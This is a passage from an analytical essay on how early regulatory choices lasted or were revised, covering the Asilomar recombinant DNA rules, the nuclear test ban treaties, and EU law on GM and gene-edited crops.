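Walters estimates that Asilomar and the RAC together set the research back by two or three years at most. He gives no calculation, and as a former member of the RAC he had some stake in the answer, but the dates make his estimate plausible. The moratorium lasted seven months and covered only two types of experiment, and much work continued during the two and a half years of strict rules that followed. The rules burdened some researchers more than others. In 1978 a Harvard team took its attempt to clone the human insulin gene to a British military laboratory because it had no access at home to the level of containment the rules required.

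Early caution also prolonged the ignorance that Collingridge described, by slowing the research that could have shown whether the caution was necessary. In the preface to his memoir, Fredrickson says that the Asilomar rules hobbled efforts to determine the actual risks. NIH planned an experiment to find out whether bacteria carrying the DNA of polyoma, a mouse virus, could infect mice. In May 1977 an opponent sued to stop it, and the court did not reject the request until March 1978. The results, published in 1979, showed that the bacteria were far less infectious than the virus itself.

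Even so, a delay of two or three years is a modest sacrifice for protection against a hazard nobody could estimate. Without a national standard, researchers might still have faced restrictions, because more towns might have written their own rules.

Most scientists complied because the field was small and relied on government funding, and the wording of the rules had little to do with it. Michael Imperiale, a virologist, told Michigan Public (2025) that "a very tiny number of people" did this kind of work, so it was possible to keep it more or less under control. Most of the money came from the federal government, chiefly NIH, and researchers who broke the rules could lose it. In 1980 Martin Cline of the University of California, Los Angeles, used recombinant DNA on two patients abroad without authorisation. The penalties affected his existing NIH grants and made it harder for him to win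 new ones for three years.

NIH has since extended its guidelines to cover all recombinant DNA research at any institution that receives NIH support for such work, whoever pays for the research, according to its *Research Involving Recombinant or Synthetic Nucleic Acid Molecules*. Companies that take no NIH money are still exempt, though most complied voluntarily in the early years. Their share of research has grown. Walters cites NIH figures showing that industry spending on health research tripled from $6.2 billion in 1986 to $18.6 billion in 1995, while federal spending doubled from $6.8 billion to $13.4 billion. Imperiale doubts that a meeting like Asilomar could happen again, now that the tools are cheap and widely available.

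### If the hazard had been real

The moratorium came thirteen months after the Gordon Conference. By the time Berg and colleagues published their letter, researchers had put DNA from toads and fruit flies into *E. coli*, along with new combinations of genes for antibiotic resistance. If one of those bacteria had been dangerous and able to compete outside the laboratory, the moratorium would have come too late.

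The early safety record was also weak evidence against a rare hazard, though it was good evidence against a common one. By 1978 scientists had completed more than 250 investigations with no sign of harm. The chance of such a clean record would be about 8% if one investigation in a hundred caused noticeable harm, and about 78% if one in a thousand did. The case for exempting K-12 therefore had to rest on the biology of the strain, which specialists had reviewed at a workshop in Falmouth, Massachusetts, in 1977.

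If an experiment had gone wrong, NIH could have tightened the rules through the same three steps it used to loosen them. That would have prevented further releases from laboratories it funded, but it would not have stopped an organism that was already spreading. Other countries and private companies would have had to decide for themselves.

Cavalieri and other critics wanted to prevent the release of a harmful organism that nobody could call back. The verdict here is *stayed open*, since three decades of research produced no new epidemic pathogen by accident. But nobody can tell how much the rules contributed, because the organisms seem to have been safer than people feared. Chargaff objected more broadly to any irreversible interference with evolution. By his standard the verdict is *closed*, at the latest since farmers began planting engineered crops over large areas in the 1990s.

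### What lasted

The containment levels changed quickly, so any lock-in at Asilomar would have to be elsewhere. In *Taking responsibility*, Hurlbut (2025) finds the meeting's legacy in the idea that scientists govern themselves and the public is supposed to trust them. He thinks this approach can win the public's acquiescence and protect scientists' autonomy for a while, but has bred "reactive distrust" in the long run.

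Part of his complaint is about who decides what counts as a risk. The organisers in 1975 kept biological weapons and the genetic engineering of humans off the agenda. Berg later replied that most of these uses were still far in the future, that a three-day meeting had to concentrate on the hazards the scientists had raised, and that people could deal with the other issues as they came closer. According to Grace, Baltimore thinks natural organisms still make more promising weapons than engineered ones, which would make the omission of weapons less serious.

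Berg's reply implies that the window for those other questions would stay open. It did for human gene therapy, and the narrow agenda in 1975 did not prevent later discussion of weapons either. The RAC took up gene therapy in the early 1980s, published criteria for judging proposals in 1985, and reviewed the first authorised experiment before it went ahead in 1990. In June 1982 the committee considered adding a weapons ban to the guidelines but decided that the 1972 treaty against biological weapons already covered the matter.

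Berg also believed that the scientists had won the public's trust by warning about their own work. The immediate reaction doesn't support him. According to Time, Asilomar set off a wave of alarming headlines, and Kennedy held his first hearing two months later. This reaction doesn't fit Hurlbut's account of short-term acquiescence very well either. Hurlbut's argument about long-term distrust is harder to check, because there is no comparable case in which scientists shared the decision with the public from the start.

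In February 2025 about 300 people met at Asilomar for an anniversary conference with a much wider guest list and agenda than the original. Luis Campos, the historian who led its organisation, described three competing memories of the 1975 meeting (Clark, 2025, *A Scientific Reckoning Returns*). Some people remember it as a model of responsible self-government, some as a needless disruption of science, and others as an elitist attempt to avoid outside regulation. All three memories leave out the role of grant funding, although on Fredrickson's account the voluntary agreements were already weakening when NIH made them conditions of its grants.

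The 2025 meeting covered biological weapons, artificial intelligence, synthetic cells and the release of engineered organisms. It produced 27 statements called "entreaties", each of which needed support from only 10% of the participants. Making Science Public's *Asilomar 1975 and 2025* (2026) points out that the scientists of 1975 made a promise about their own conduct, which NIH could turn into rules. In the entreaties, the signatories ask other people to act and commit themselves to nothing. Agreement in 1975 may have depended partly on the narrow agenda, though a small field and a funder ready to act surely helped as well.

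### The 2026 revision

NIH can still revise its guidelines without much trouble. NIH (2024) amended them after a 62-day comment period, and the changes took effect on 30 September of that year. It now plans to replace them. NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026), published on 19 August, contains a draft policy for all laboratory research with biological hazards to human health, including natural pathogens and toxins. Comments closed on 19 October. The policy will take effect six months after NIH publishes the final text, so the existing guidelines will apply until at least the spring of 2027.

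The draft continues a shift towards local control that began in 1979. A comparison table from NIH (2026) shows that local committees must now get NIH's approval before lowering containment for any project. Under the draft, they would generally need it only for first requests involving the two most dangerous groups of organisms. A single committee member could approve some low-risk work. In return, institutions would have to post their incident reports online. The federal government has separately banned two categories of the highest-risk research, according to NIH's *Biosafety and Biosecurity Policy*.

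The longest-lasting early choice was to regulate a technique. For fifty years, the NIH Guidelines have covered organisms altered with recombinant DNA, while work with unaltered pathogens has come under separate rules and guidance. NIH could have widened the scope in any revision, so the limit looks more like habit than lock-in. The draft would drop the distinction between altered and unaltered organisms for hazards to human health, but it does not cover engineered plants or any deliberate release outside the laboratory.

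## Nuclear test bans and the effect of a partial agreement

The pause in recombinant DNA research lasted seven months and ended in agreed rules, but the first pause in nuclear testing lasted nearly three years, and the year after it ended was the busiest year of testing on record. The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain, the only countries that had tested nuclear weapons by then, stopped in the autumn of 1958 while they negotiated a permanent ban. The Soviet Union resumed in September 1961 and the United States two weeks later, according to Atomic Archive's *Limited Test Ban Treaty*. In 1963 the three governments settled for a treaty that banned all tests except those underground. Some supporters of a full ban came to think that this compromise had lost them their chance of getting one.

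### A forecast of twenty nuclear powers

The demand for a ban began with fallout. In March 1954 an American hydrogen bomb at Bikini Atoll exploded with more force than its designers expected. Its fallout contaminated nearby islanders and the crew of a Japanese fishing boat, one of whom died. The next month, India's prime minister called for a standstill on testing. Researchers later found radioactive strontium from the tests in children's teeth, according to a history of the negotiations by UNIDIR, the United Nations' institute for disarmament research.

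By 1963 President John F. Kennedy was also arguing that a test ban would help limit the spread of nuclear weapons. In *The President's News Conference* of 21 March, Kennedy (1963) warned that without a ban there might be ten nuclear powers by 1970 instead of four, and 15 or 20 by 1975. In a speech that year, which the Nuclear Museum quotes, he listed "the further spread of nuclear arms" among the greatest hazards that a treaty would help to control.

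The forecast was much too high. In 1970 there were five declared nuclear powers, plus Israel, which had probably built its first weapons a few years earlier. India's test in 1974 brought the number to seven at most. In 2026 there are nine.

The low number of nuclear-armed states doesn't prove Kennedy wrong, because he was describing a world without a test ban and a partial ban followed. But the treaty probably did little to keep the number low. India joined the 1963 treaty and didn't break it by testing in 1974, because the treaty allowed underground tests. A country can also build a fairly reliable simple bomb without testing it, as an earlier UNIDIR guide explains, and needs tests mainly to make its weapons smaller and more powerful.

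The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 addressed the spread of nuclear weapons more directly, by barring its members from acquiring them unless they had tested one before 1967. American promises to defend West Germany and Japan also gave both countries, which were capable of building nuclear weapons, less reason to do so. The window for keeping the number of nuclear powers small *stayed open*.

### Telling a bomb from an earthquake

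Radioactive debris reveals a nuclear test in the open air, but an underground test may produce only a tremor, as thousands of earthquakes do. In the summer of 1958, scientists from eight countries met in Geneva to work out how to tell underground tests from earthquakes.

The scientists relied on the first movement of the ground to tell explosions from earthquakes. An explosion pushes rock outwards in every direction, so every seismometer should record a push first. In an earthquake, blocks of rock slide past each other, so some instruments record a push and others a pull. To collect enough readings, the scientists proposed 160 to 170 control posts on land and about ten ships, each with 30 specialists, or more than 5,000 people in total. According to UNIDIR's guide, even this network would have missed underground explosions below 5 kilotons, about a third of the force of the Hiroshima bomb.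 The scientists had also based their method on a single American test.

The American weapons laboratories then found a way that a country could evade a test ban. If a bomb explodes in a large underground cavity, the air absorbs much of the shock and the surrounding rock shakes far less. Engineers call this decoupling. An American experiment in a salt cavity in 1966 measured a reduction of about seventyfold, which would make a 5-kiloton explosion look like one of about 70 tons. According to UNIDIR's history, a group of scientists around the physicist Edward Teller designed the laboratories' studies to undermine President Eisenhower's plan for a ban. That may be true, but decoupling was real, and Eisenhower's officials could not answer the objection that it could hide tests. In 1960 they offered a partial ban instead.

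The remaining way to check doubtful tremors was to send inspectors, whom the Soviet Union saw as spies. In December 1962, the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev wrote to Kennedy that he would drop his absolute opposition to inspections but accept no more than two or three a year, according to the Arms Control Association's *Limited Test Ban Treaty Turns 50*. The United States lowered its minimum to seven.

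The difference between three and seven inspections a year could matter. Suppose that instruments recorded 100 suspicious tremors in the Soviet Union in a year, and that ten were secret tests. Inspectors who picked three tremors at random would have a 27% chance of visiting at least one test. With seven visits, the chance would be 53%. Real inspectors would do better by starting with the most suspicious tremors, and a government might not risk even a 27% chance of exposure.

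A compromise of five inspections a year would not have produced a treaty, because the two sides also disagreed about the rest of the verification system. The encyclopedia entry *Limited Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* lists disputes over the number and location of control posts. The Soviet Union also wanted a veto over all operations, while the United States wanted inspections to be automatic.

### Ten days in Moscow

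Negotiators from the three governments met in Moscow on 15 July 1963 and agreed on a text within ten days, according to Atomic Archive's *Limited Test Ban Treaty (1963)*. They could move so fast because they had left out underground tests. Leaving them out removed the need for on-site inspections, according to JFK Library's *Nuclear Test Ban Treaty*. Each country would monitor the others with its own instruments.

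The treaty bans nuclear explosions in the air, under water and in space. It allows underground tests as long as the debris stays within the testing country's borders. The treaty took effect that October, as soon as the three original parties had ratified it. More than a hundred other countries joined, but France and China refused and kept testing in the atmosphere until 1974 and 1980 respectively.

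The usual tallies show what happened to the number of tests:

| | 1957 | 1958 | 1959 | 1960 | 1961 | 1962 | 1963 | 1964 | 1965 | 1966 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 32 | 77 | 0 | 0 | 10 | 96 | 47 | 45 | 38 | 48 |
| Soviet Union | 16 | 34 | 0 | 0 | 59 | 79 | 0 | 9 | 14 | 18 |
| All countries | 55 | 116 | 0 | 3 | 71 | 178 | 50 | 60 | 58 | 76 |

The 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty moved testing underground without reducing it. The world averaged 57 tests a year from 1955 to 1958 and 67 from 1964 to 1968. Testing did fall by more than half from its 1962 level, but that year was exceptional because the United States and the Soviet Union were making up for the 1958–1961 pause in testing. The United States had already begun moving its tests underground before the treaty, with 67 underground tests between September 1961 and the end of 1962.

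The treaty did much more about fallout. According to UNIDIR's guide, the amount reaching the ground peaked in 1963 and then dropped rapidly. Fallout is a stock harm, like CFCs, but most of the debris leaves the air within a few years. Strontium that already reached soil and bones lasts longer, losing half its radioactivity about every 29 years. For people who mainly wanted clean air, the verdict is *stayed open*, because the partial ban gave them most of what they asked for.

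### Whether the partial ban spoiled a full one

Most campaigners wanted a total ban on nuclear testing, but they had won public support by talking about radioactive milk and children's teeth. UNIDIR's history argues that once the tests went underground, the public lost its most visible reminder of the arms race, and the campaign for a full ban lost much of its force. Address translation similarly weakened the case for IPv6 by relieving the address shortage that would have pushed people to switch.

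The historian Paul Boyer reported in 1984 that 64% of Americans had named nuclear war as the country's most urgent problem in 1959, but only 16% did in 1964. The treaty can't account for all of this drop in concern, because the Cuban missile crisis had ended peacefully in 1962, relations with Moscow were improving, and the peace movement soon turned to Vietnam.

Kennedy also had to make concessions at home to win support for the treaty. The Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the armed forces, would support it only with four safeguards: a vigorous programme of underground tests, well-funded weapons laboratories, readiness to resume testing in the atmosphere, and better detection of foreign tests. They had in mind the end of the moratorium, when the Soviet Union exploded 59 devices in the last four months of 1961 and the United States, caught unprepared, managed ten. Kennedy gave the Senate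 written assurances on all four points.

Kennedy publicly called the treaty a "small step towards peace". But the government had also given assurances that it would continue underground testing, which made it harder to reach a full ban that would stop those tests. Laboratories hired people and planned their work around a steady supply of tests, and the tests helped produce compact warheads for multiple-warhead missiles.

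The usual reply is that a full ban was not available in 1963, so nobody gave one up. There is good evidence for this. The Joint Chiefs and the congressional committee on atomic energy opposed a full ban, and the three proposals Kennedy's team took to Moscow were all for partial bans. The Senate approved the partial treaty by 80 votes to 19. Approval required two-thirds, or 66 votes, so a full ban could have lost only 14 of those supporters, and it could not have come with the promise of continued underground tests.

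A full ban therefore fails the test for a useful counterfactual, since the decision-makers did not come close to adopting it. A better counterfactual is a partial ban that also set out the next step. In late 1962, 37 non-nuclear countries asked the UN General Assembly for either a full ban or a limited one with a temporary halt to underground tests. The 1963 treaty contains no such halt, no limit on the size of underground explosions and no date for further talks. In the preamble, the parties say only that they are determined to continue negotiating. It is doubtful that the Senate would have accepted even a one-year halt, given what the Joint Chiefs were asking for, but a halt was a much smaller demand than a full ban.

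The partial ban probably did not prevent a full ban in 1963. But it removed much of the pressure that might have produced one later in the decade, and it gave people who wanted to continue testing a promise they could cite.

### A high threshold and a blocked amendment

In 1974 the two superpowers reached another partial agreement, the Threshold Test Ban Treaty, which limited underground military tests to 150 kilotons, ten times the force of the Hiroshima bomb. UNIDIR's history quotes John Edmonds, who led Britain's delegation in later talks, as saying the treaty put no serious limit on weapons development. It also quotes the Swedish negotiator Alva Myrdal, who called the treaty a "disgraceful conspiracy" because she thought it gave the public a show of restraint while stifling efforts at a total ban.

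President Jimmy Carter agreed that the threshold was too high and sought a full ban. In talks with Britain and the Soviet Union from 1977 to 1980, his negotiators got further than anyone had before. The Soviet Union accepted the idea of foreign-designed seismic stations on its territory. But the American laboratories argued that they needed tests to keep existing weapons reliable, and Carter retreated from a permanent ban to one lasting five years, then three. The Soviet invasion of Afghanistan damaged relations, and President Reagan did not resume the talks.

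The reliability argument was weaker than it sounded. Its supporters said that nuclear tests had uncovered 75% of all reliability problems in the American stockpile. Yet according to UNIDIR's guide, only 0.4% of American tests between 1945 and 1986 were meant to check reliability. Both figures can be right, since a test done for another purpose may reveal a fault. But a government that worried mainly about ageing weapons would have tested more of them.

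In 1988, non-nuclear countries proposed amending the 1963 treaty to make it a full test ban. A third of the parties can require the treaty's depositaries, its three original parties, to call an amendment conference, but an amendment needs the approval of a majority of all parties, including those three. The Arms Control Association's *Limited Test Ban Treaty (LTBT)* notes that the United States strongly opposed the proposal.

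The amendment conference met in New York in January 1991. According to Hansard (1991), the record of the British parliament, a majority voted only to have the conference's president hold consultations on resuming later. Britain voted against even that. Its minister told parliament that the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva was a better forum. That body works by consensus, so Britain would have had a veto there too. Later that year a British delegate told a United Nations committee that his country still needed to conduct some underground tests. The amendment never came to a vote. The 1963 rule let ordinary members start the debate but gave each of three governments a veto.

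### How the testing stopped

The amendment conference could not end nuclear testing, but individual governments began to suspend it themselves. The Soviet Union carried out its last test in October 1990 and announced a moratorium a year later. It had also stopped testing for 19 months from 1985, but the United States had continued. This time the Cold War was over. France paused its tests in April 1992, and the US Congress imposed a temporary halt that autumn.

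The American law allowed at most 15 more tests after the halt, including any British tests in Nevada, according to a former official in an interview published by ADST (2016). The tests had to be for safety or reliability. After 30 September 1996, the United States could not test at all unless another country did. Testing had previously continued if the president did nothing, but under the new law it would end. President Clinton extended the halt and never used the 15 tests.

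The 1995 deadline for extending the Non-Proliferation Treaty also helped. The treaty had an initial term of 25 years, and non-nuclear countries used the decision on whether to extend it to demand a test ban. In May 1995 the members extended the treaty indefinitely and agreed on a programme that included a full ban by the end of 1996. The non-nuclear countries got a negotiated text, but they can no longer threaten to withhold an extension.

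Negotiators in Geneva produced the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty in the summer of 1996. India blocked consensus, so supporters took the text to the General Assembly, which adopted it by vote on 10 September (IPPNW, *30 years later*, 2026). The treaty bans "any nuclear weapon test explosion or any other nuclear explosion" (*Nuclear Weapon Testing Treaties*, 2026).

### Forty-four vetoes

The treaty enters into force 180 days after 44 named countries have ratified it. These are the countries that took part in the final negotiations and had nuclear reactors for power or research. Britain, China and Russia, among others, insisted on including every country that might build a bomb, India in particular. This gave India a veto over the treaty's entry into force, even though it had already said that it would not sign.

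Even without India, the requirement that all 44 countries ratify would have been hard to meet. If each were 95% likely to ratify, independently of the others, the chance that all would is about 10%. At 99% each, it is still only 64%. The 1963 treaty needed three ratifications, and the Montreal Protocol needed 11, from countries that together accounted for two-thirds of the world's use of CFCs. Governments watch one another, though, so ratification by the United States might lead China to ratify, but this also gives each government a reason to wait.

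The entry-into-force rule of the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty is almost impossible to correct through the treaty's own procedures. The conference of member states can decide most questions of substance by a two-thirds vote and can sit as an amendment conference, but it first meets only after the treaty has entered into force. Countries that have ratified the treaty could agree to apply it among themselves in the meantime, but most of them have no nuclear weapons to test.

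The US Senate rejected the treaty in October 1999 by 51 votes to 48. Opponents said that it would hinder the modernisation of American weapons and that other countries would cheat without being caught, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Bill Clinton Signs the Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty*. Presidents Obama and Biden supported ratification but never had enough votes. Russia ratified the treaty in 2000 but withdrew its ratification in 2023, saying that it was matching the American position. It remains a signatory.

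At the end of 2008, 148 countries had ratified the test ban treaty, but nine of the 44 whose ratification it needs to enter into force had not. By September 2026 the total had reached 179, and the number missing from the 44 was still nine, because Indonesia had ratified in 2012 but Russia had later withdrawn its ratification. Russia remains a signatory. The United States, China, Israel, Egypt and Iran have signed but not ratified, and India, Pakistan and North Korea have not signed. This is lock-in in the strict sense, since nearly every government wants the treaty in force and the revision rule prevents it.

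### Restraint without a treaty in force

Governments have nevertheless almost stopped testing. India and Pakistan tested in May 1998 and then announced moratoria. North Korea is the only country known to have exploded a nuclear device this century, and the last of its six tests was in September 2017.

The treaty's monitoring network, which uses seismic, underwater, sound and radiation sensors, has been running provisionally for years. Daryl Kimball, the head of the Arms Control Association, said in a speech the association published as *The CTBT at 30* (2026) that the network works better than the negotiators expected. A government that sets off a sizeable bomb can therefore expect others to find out.

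The countries with the most experience also have the least to gain from testing. The United States carried out more than half of the world's 2,000 or so tests and has the data from all of them. Experts told Losey (2025), in *Experts*, that if it resumed testing, other countries would follow and get a chance to catch up. The laboratories have also found substitutes. nuclear-news' *America Leans on Fusion Breakthroughs to Turbocharge Its Nuclear Weapon Arsenal* (2026) describes a fusion plant under construction in New Mexico that will expose weapon parts to the stresses of a nuclear blast. In 1963 Kennedy got the laboratories to accept the partial ban by promising them more tests. In the 1990s Clinton offered them computers and experimental machines that made tests less necessary, a promise that was compatible with a full ban.

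The verdict on a full test ban is *narrowed*. Countries have a finished treaty text and a long halt in testing, but these came more than three decades after the partial ban, and any government can end its moratorium by announcement. The verdict on a ban in time to hold back the weapons of the 1970s and 1980s is *closed*. Countries carried out about 600 tests up to the end of 1963 and more than 1,400 after that.

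### The threat to resume

In October 2025 President Trump wrote that, because of other countries' testing programmes, he had told the Department of War "to start testing our Nuclear Weapons on an equal basis". His meaning was unclear. Lewis and Stein (2025), in *A Return to Nuclear Testing*, pointed out that the Department of Energy is responsible for testing warheads, and that some people took the order to be about missiles. The energy secretary soon denied any plan for nuclear explosions. The Council on Foreign Relations reports that the United States had not carried out a nuclear explosion by late September 2026.

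*UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty* (Lederer, 2026) reports that Trump accused Russia and China of testing in secret, which both deny. Early in 2026 the United States specifically alleged that there had been a very small explosion at China's old test site, Lop Nur, in June 2020. Kimball said the seismic data are inconclusive. The treaty provides for on-site inspections in such cases, but only once it is in force. The 44-state rule has therefore blocked inspections that could help settle a dispute that now threatens the moratorium.

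The technical argument has barely changed since Teller's day. On 30 September 2026, the US National Nuclear Security Administration set off conventional explosives underground in Nevada to improve its ability to detect small nuclear tests (NNSA, 2026). According to *U.S. Mimics "Decoupled" Nuclear Detonation By Blowing Up A Tunnel Conventionally* (Trevithick, 2026), the experiment imitated a decoupled explosion, the kind of hidden test that China is alleged to have carried out.

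New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear arsenals, expired in February 2026 without a replacement. Kimball wants the nuclear powers to agree on voluntary checks at their test sites without waiting for the test ban to enter into force. Atwood and Winkie (2026) reported on 6 October, in *US and China discussing reciprocal nuclear site visits*, that the Trump administration is pressing China for such visits. Two governments could arrange them without the consent of the other 42 countries on the list.

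## GM crops and legal categories that are hard to reopen

The nuclear test ban treaty cannot enter into force until 44 named countries ratify it. The European Union can change its law on genetically modified (GM) crops without unanimity, but it still took 36 years to make a large exception to the definition that law is based on.

Breeders make a GM crop by adding genes in a laboratory, often from another species. Most GM crops on sale survive a weedkiller or make their own insecticide. American farmers began planting them widely in 1996, and over 90% of the country's maize and soya is now GM. EU farmers grow only one GM crop, a type of maize, nearly all of it in Spain. The difference is partly due to two decisions officials made before GM seed went on sale.

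### Two definitions

In June 1986 the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) announced that engineered organisms did not need a separate law. Under OSTP's *Coordinated Framework for Regulation of Biotechnology* (1986), each product is handled by the agency that already handles products with the same use: the Food and Drug Administration for foods, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) for microbial pesticides, and the Department of Agriculture (USDA) for plants. Officials reasoned that existing laws would protect the public sooner than new ones, and they expected the framework to evolve. Fogleman (1987), in *Regulating Science*, objected that these laws were meant for finished products, not for research.

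The old laws fitted some new products badly. USDA had authority over plant pests, so it required a permit for engineered plants that contained genetic material from a pest. Most early GM crops did, because engineers used a tumour-causing soil bacterium to carry genes into the plant, or DNA from a plant virus to switch the genes on. The lawn-care company Scotts developed two grasses that survive the weedkiller glyphosate. Its creeping bentgrass needed a permit because it contained pest DNA, but in 2011 USDA decided that it had no authority over the company's Kentucky bluegrass, which contained none. The two grasses had the same trait, so the process used to make them determined whether USDA regulated them, although people often say that American law judges the product and European law the process.

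In April 1990 the European Community, the EU's forerunner, made the genetically modified organism (GMO) a legal category. The Council of the European Communities' *Council Directive 90/220/EEC* (1990) defines a GMO as an organism with genetic changes that mating and natural recombination do not produce, and an annex lists techniques to clarify the definition. Anyone who wanted to release a GMO, whatever its traits, first had to assess its environmental risks and get consent. The directive exempted older techniques with a long safety record, in particular using radiation or chemicals to cause random mutations. A breeder could therefore sell a useful mutant grown from irradiated seeds without GMO review, while adding a single gene triggered the full procedure.

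Europe could have done without the new category. In 1986 experts at the OECD, an organisation of industrial countries, found no scientific basis for special legislation on recombinant DNA. But Denmark passed a gene technology law that year, and the directive lists differing national rules as one reason for common rules. Without the directive, Europe would probably have had several laws instead of one, all based on technique.

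### The halt and the trade dispute

Under the 1990 directive, all the governments had to vote on an application if even one had an unresolved objection. At first this did not greatly hinder approval. In 1998 governments backed MON810, a maize that makes its own insecticide, by 10 votes to 1 with 4 abstentions, according to *Reviewing the decision-making process on genetically modified organisms (GMOs)* (2015) by the European Commission, the EU's executive.

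Public opinion was already turning against GM crops. In 1996 the British government admitted that "mad cow disease" had probably infected people, after years of assurances that beef was safe. The first American GM soya reached European ports that autumn. In June 1999 five governments, including France and Italy, said they would block approvals until the EU had rules for labelling and tracing GM products. The EU approved no new GM crop from October 1998 to May 2004. By then it had adopted labelling and tracing rules, which gave the five governments much of what they had asked for.

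The United States, Canada and Argentina took the matter to the World Trade Organization (WTO). The EU denied that a moratorium existed. USTR's *Measures Affecting the Approval and Marketing of Biotech Products* reports that the WTO panel found in September 2006 that a general moratorium had existed in practice between June 1999 and August 2003 and had caused "undue delays". IISD, a research institute, counts 24 products whose approval the EU had unduly delayed. The panel also ruled against national bans on crops that the EU had already approved, because the governments had not offered enough scientific evidence for them.

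The ruling was narrower than it sounds. The *Summary of the conclusions and recommendations* from the Oakland Institute, an advocacy group, notes that the panel dismissed the other claims against the general moratorium and recommended no action on it because approvals had resumed. The EU had broken trade law by failing to decide in time, but it could still take its time over approvals, and few farmers outside Spain saw any difference.

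### How an application gets stuck

Since 2003 an application to grow a GM crop has gone through these steps:

1. The company applies to a member state.
2. The European Food Safety Authority (EFSA) assesses the risks together with national scientific bodies.
3. The Commission drafts a decision, and officials from the member states vote on it. To adopt it they need a qualified majority, which now means 55% of the states with 65% of the EU's population. To reject it they need the same.
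4. If neither side has a qualified majority, an appeal committee of member states votes under the same rule.
5. If that vote also ends in "no opinion", the Commission decides alone.

The European Commission reports that by 2015 no vote on a GM application under these rules had produced a qualified majority for or against. Deadlock is rare elsewhere. In 2012, only 82 of 1,946 votes in EU committees of this type, about 4%, ended without an opinion.

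A February 2014 vote on maize 1507, another insect-resistant variety, shows how wide the middle ground is. Nineteen governments, representing about 53% of the EU's population, opposed the crop. Five governments, representing 25%, supported it, and four, including Germany and representing 22%, abstained. The opponents fell short under the older system of weights then in use, and 53% would fall short of the present threshold too. Mühlböck and Tosun (2017), in *How EU member states have tried (and failed) to reach agreement*, describe abstention as a softer form of approval, because it denies opponents the majority they need while the abstaining government avoids responsibility.

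This default produces plenty of approvals for imports. After a deadlock over GM maize in 2023, the Commission approved the crops for food and feed (EU Reporter, 2023), and it cleared or renewed four more in December 2025. For cultivation, the Commission has mostly put off the last step, which has no deadline.

Maize 1507 is the best example. The company Pioneer applied for approval in 2001 and sued the European Commission for inaction in 2007, according to EUbusiness. A second suit ended in a 2013 ruling that the Commission had to put a draft decision to governments. The campaign network ARC2020 stresses that the court did not require the Commission to approve the crop. In another vote in 2017, 13 governments voted against, 8 voted in favour and 7 abstained, according to GMWatch, which opposes GM crops. Since March of that year the Commission has been free to decide by itself. Meunier (2024)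 reports in *Through its silence, the European Commission has been keeping Mon810 maize authorised* that it still had not decided in late 2024.

The same inaction keeps MON810 legal. Its ten-year approval was due to expire in 2008, but the law automatically extends an approval until the Commission rules on the renewal. Delay therefore preserves the status quo, which protects the one crop approved early and keeps out those submitted for approval later.

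The Commission's reluctance is a political choice. Before 2011 the rules required it to adopt its own proposal after a deadlock; since then it "may" do so but does not have to. The Commission reads EU law as requiring a decision within a reasonable time. According to the Commission's reply to a Parliament resolution, Parliament has argued that the Commission could refuse any crop that lacks a qualified majority without a change in the law.

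### National opt-outs

Several governments had banned crops that the EU had approved. In July 2004 EFSA found nothing in the latest evidence to justify the bans, so the Commission had to propose lifting them. The vote that November ended in deadlock, according to Times Higher Education's *GMOs*. Although environment ministers could not always agree about a crop, in June 2005 they reached a qualified majority to let governments keep their bans.

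A 2015 directive turned this into a rule by allowing governments to ban the cultivation of an approved GMO for reasons other than safety, such as farm policy. By the end of that year, 19 of the 28 member states had excluded all or part of their territory from cultivation. The seed company Syngenta withdrew two of its four cultivation applications that October. *Syngenta withdraws applications for cultivation authorisation for two maizes* (Agence Europe, 2015) attributes the decision to the opt-outs.

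By Meunier's count, the 18 of these countries still in the EU represent at least 71.5% of the votes, enough to refuse the renewal of MON810 for everyone, but they failed to do so in 2017. A government that has already exempted its own fields has less reason to oppose the crop in neighbouring countries, much as address translation gave internet providers less reason to adopt IPv6. But the opt-outs can't fully explain the failure, since Germany had abstained in 2014, before they existed.

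The Commission twice tried to change the procedure. In 2015 it proposed similar opt-outs for GM food and feed, which Parliament rejected. In 2017 it proposed to ignore abstentions when counting the appeal committee's votes, but that proposal stalled. On the population figures above, the change would have turned the 2014 deadlock into a rejection, because the opponents represented about 68% of the population of the countries that took a side.

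### Gene editing under a 1990 definition

CRISPR, a gene-editing tool that researchers described in 2012, can change a few letters of a plant's DNA without adding any from another species. The change may be indistinguishable from a natural mutation. French farmers' and environmental groups went to court to have such plants treated as GMOs.

Whether gene-edited plants had to go through the full GMO procedure depended on the exemption for older mutation techniques, which Inf'OGM (2018), a French group critical of GMOs, traces to the Commission's first draft in 1988. Officials had tried to spare familiar methods from unnecessary review, and gene editing had not yet been invented. In January 2018 an adviser to the EU's Court of Justice argued that the exemption did not depend on a technique's safety record. In July the judges ruled that it did, so edited plants had to go through the full procedure.

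EU lawmakers could have changed the definition at any time, but doing so took years. In November 2019 governments asked the Commission for a study, which it published in April 2021. The Commission proposed a law in July 2023, and a dispute over patents then delayed the talks. On 21 April 2026, 18 of the 27 governments, representing 66.59% of the population, voted in favour (Inf'OGM, *EU Council approves deregulation of GMOs/NGTs*, 2026). The threshold was 65%, so losing any supporting country with more than about seven million people would have blocked the law. France, with about 15% of the population, had recently changed sides. Parliament approved the law on 17 June. According to the European Commission, it entered into force on 16 July 2026 and will apply from 17 July 2028, ten years after the ruling. Until then the old rules cover edited plants.

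The law covers plants made with "new genomic techniques" and divides them into two categories, described in the European Parliament's *Plants obtained by certain new genomic techniques and their food and feed* (2026):

| | Category 1 | Category 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Plants covered | Limited changes that conventional breeding could have produced | More extensive or complex changes |
| Before sale | Check that the plant qualifies | Risk assessment and authorisation |
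| Labelling | Seed only | Seed and products |
| National cultivation bans | No | Yes |

Plants that tolerate herbicides or make a known insecticide cannot enter category 1, so the traits behind most GM crops don't qualify for its lighter rules. Organic farmers may not use plants from either category. The farm lobby Copa-Cogeca called the law a "landmark decision" (Agriland's *Rules on new genomic techniques adopted by European Parliament*). Austria voted against it, arguing that dropping risk assessment for category 1 breaches the precautionary principle and a UN treaty on GMOs (Agence Europe's *EU Council adopts text governing use of new genomic techniques*).

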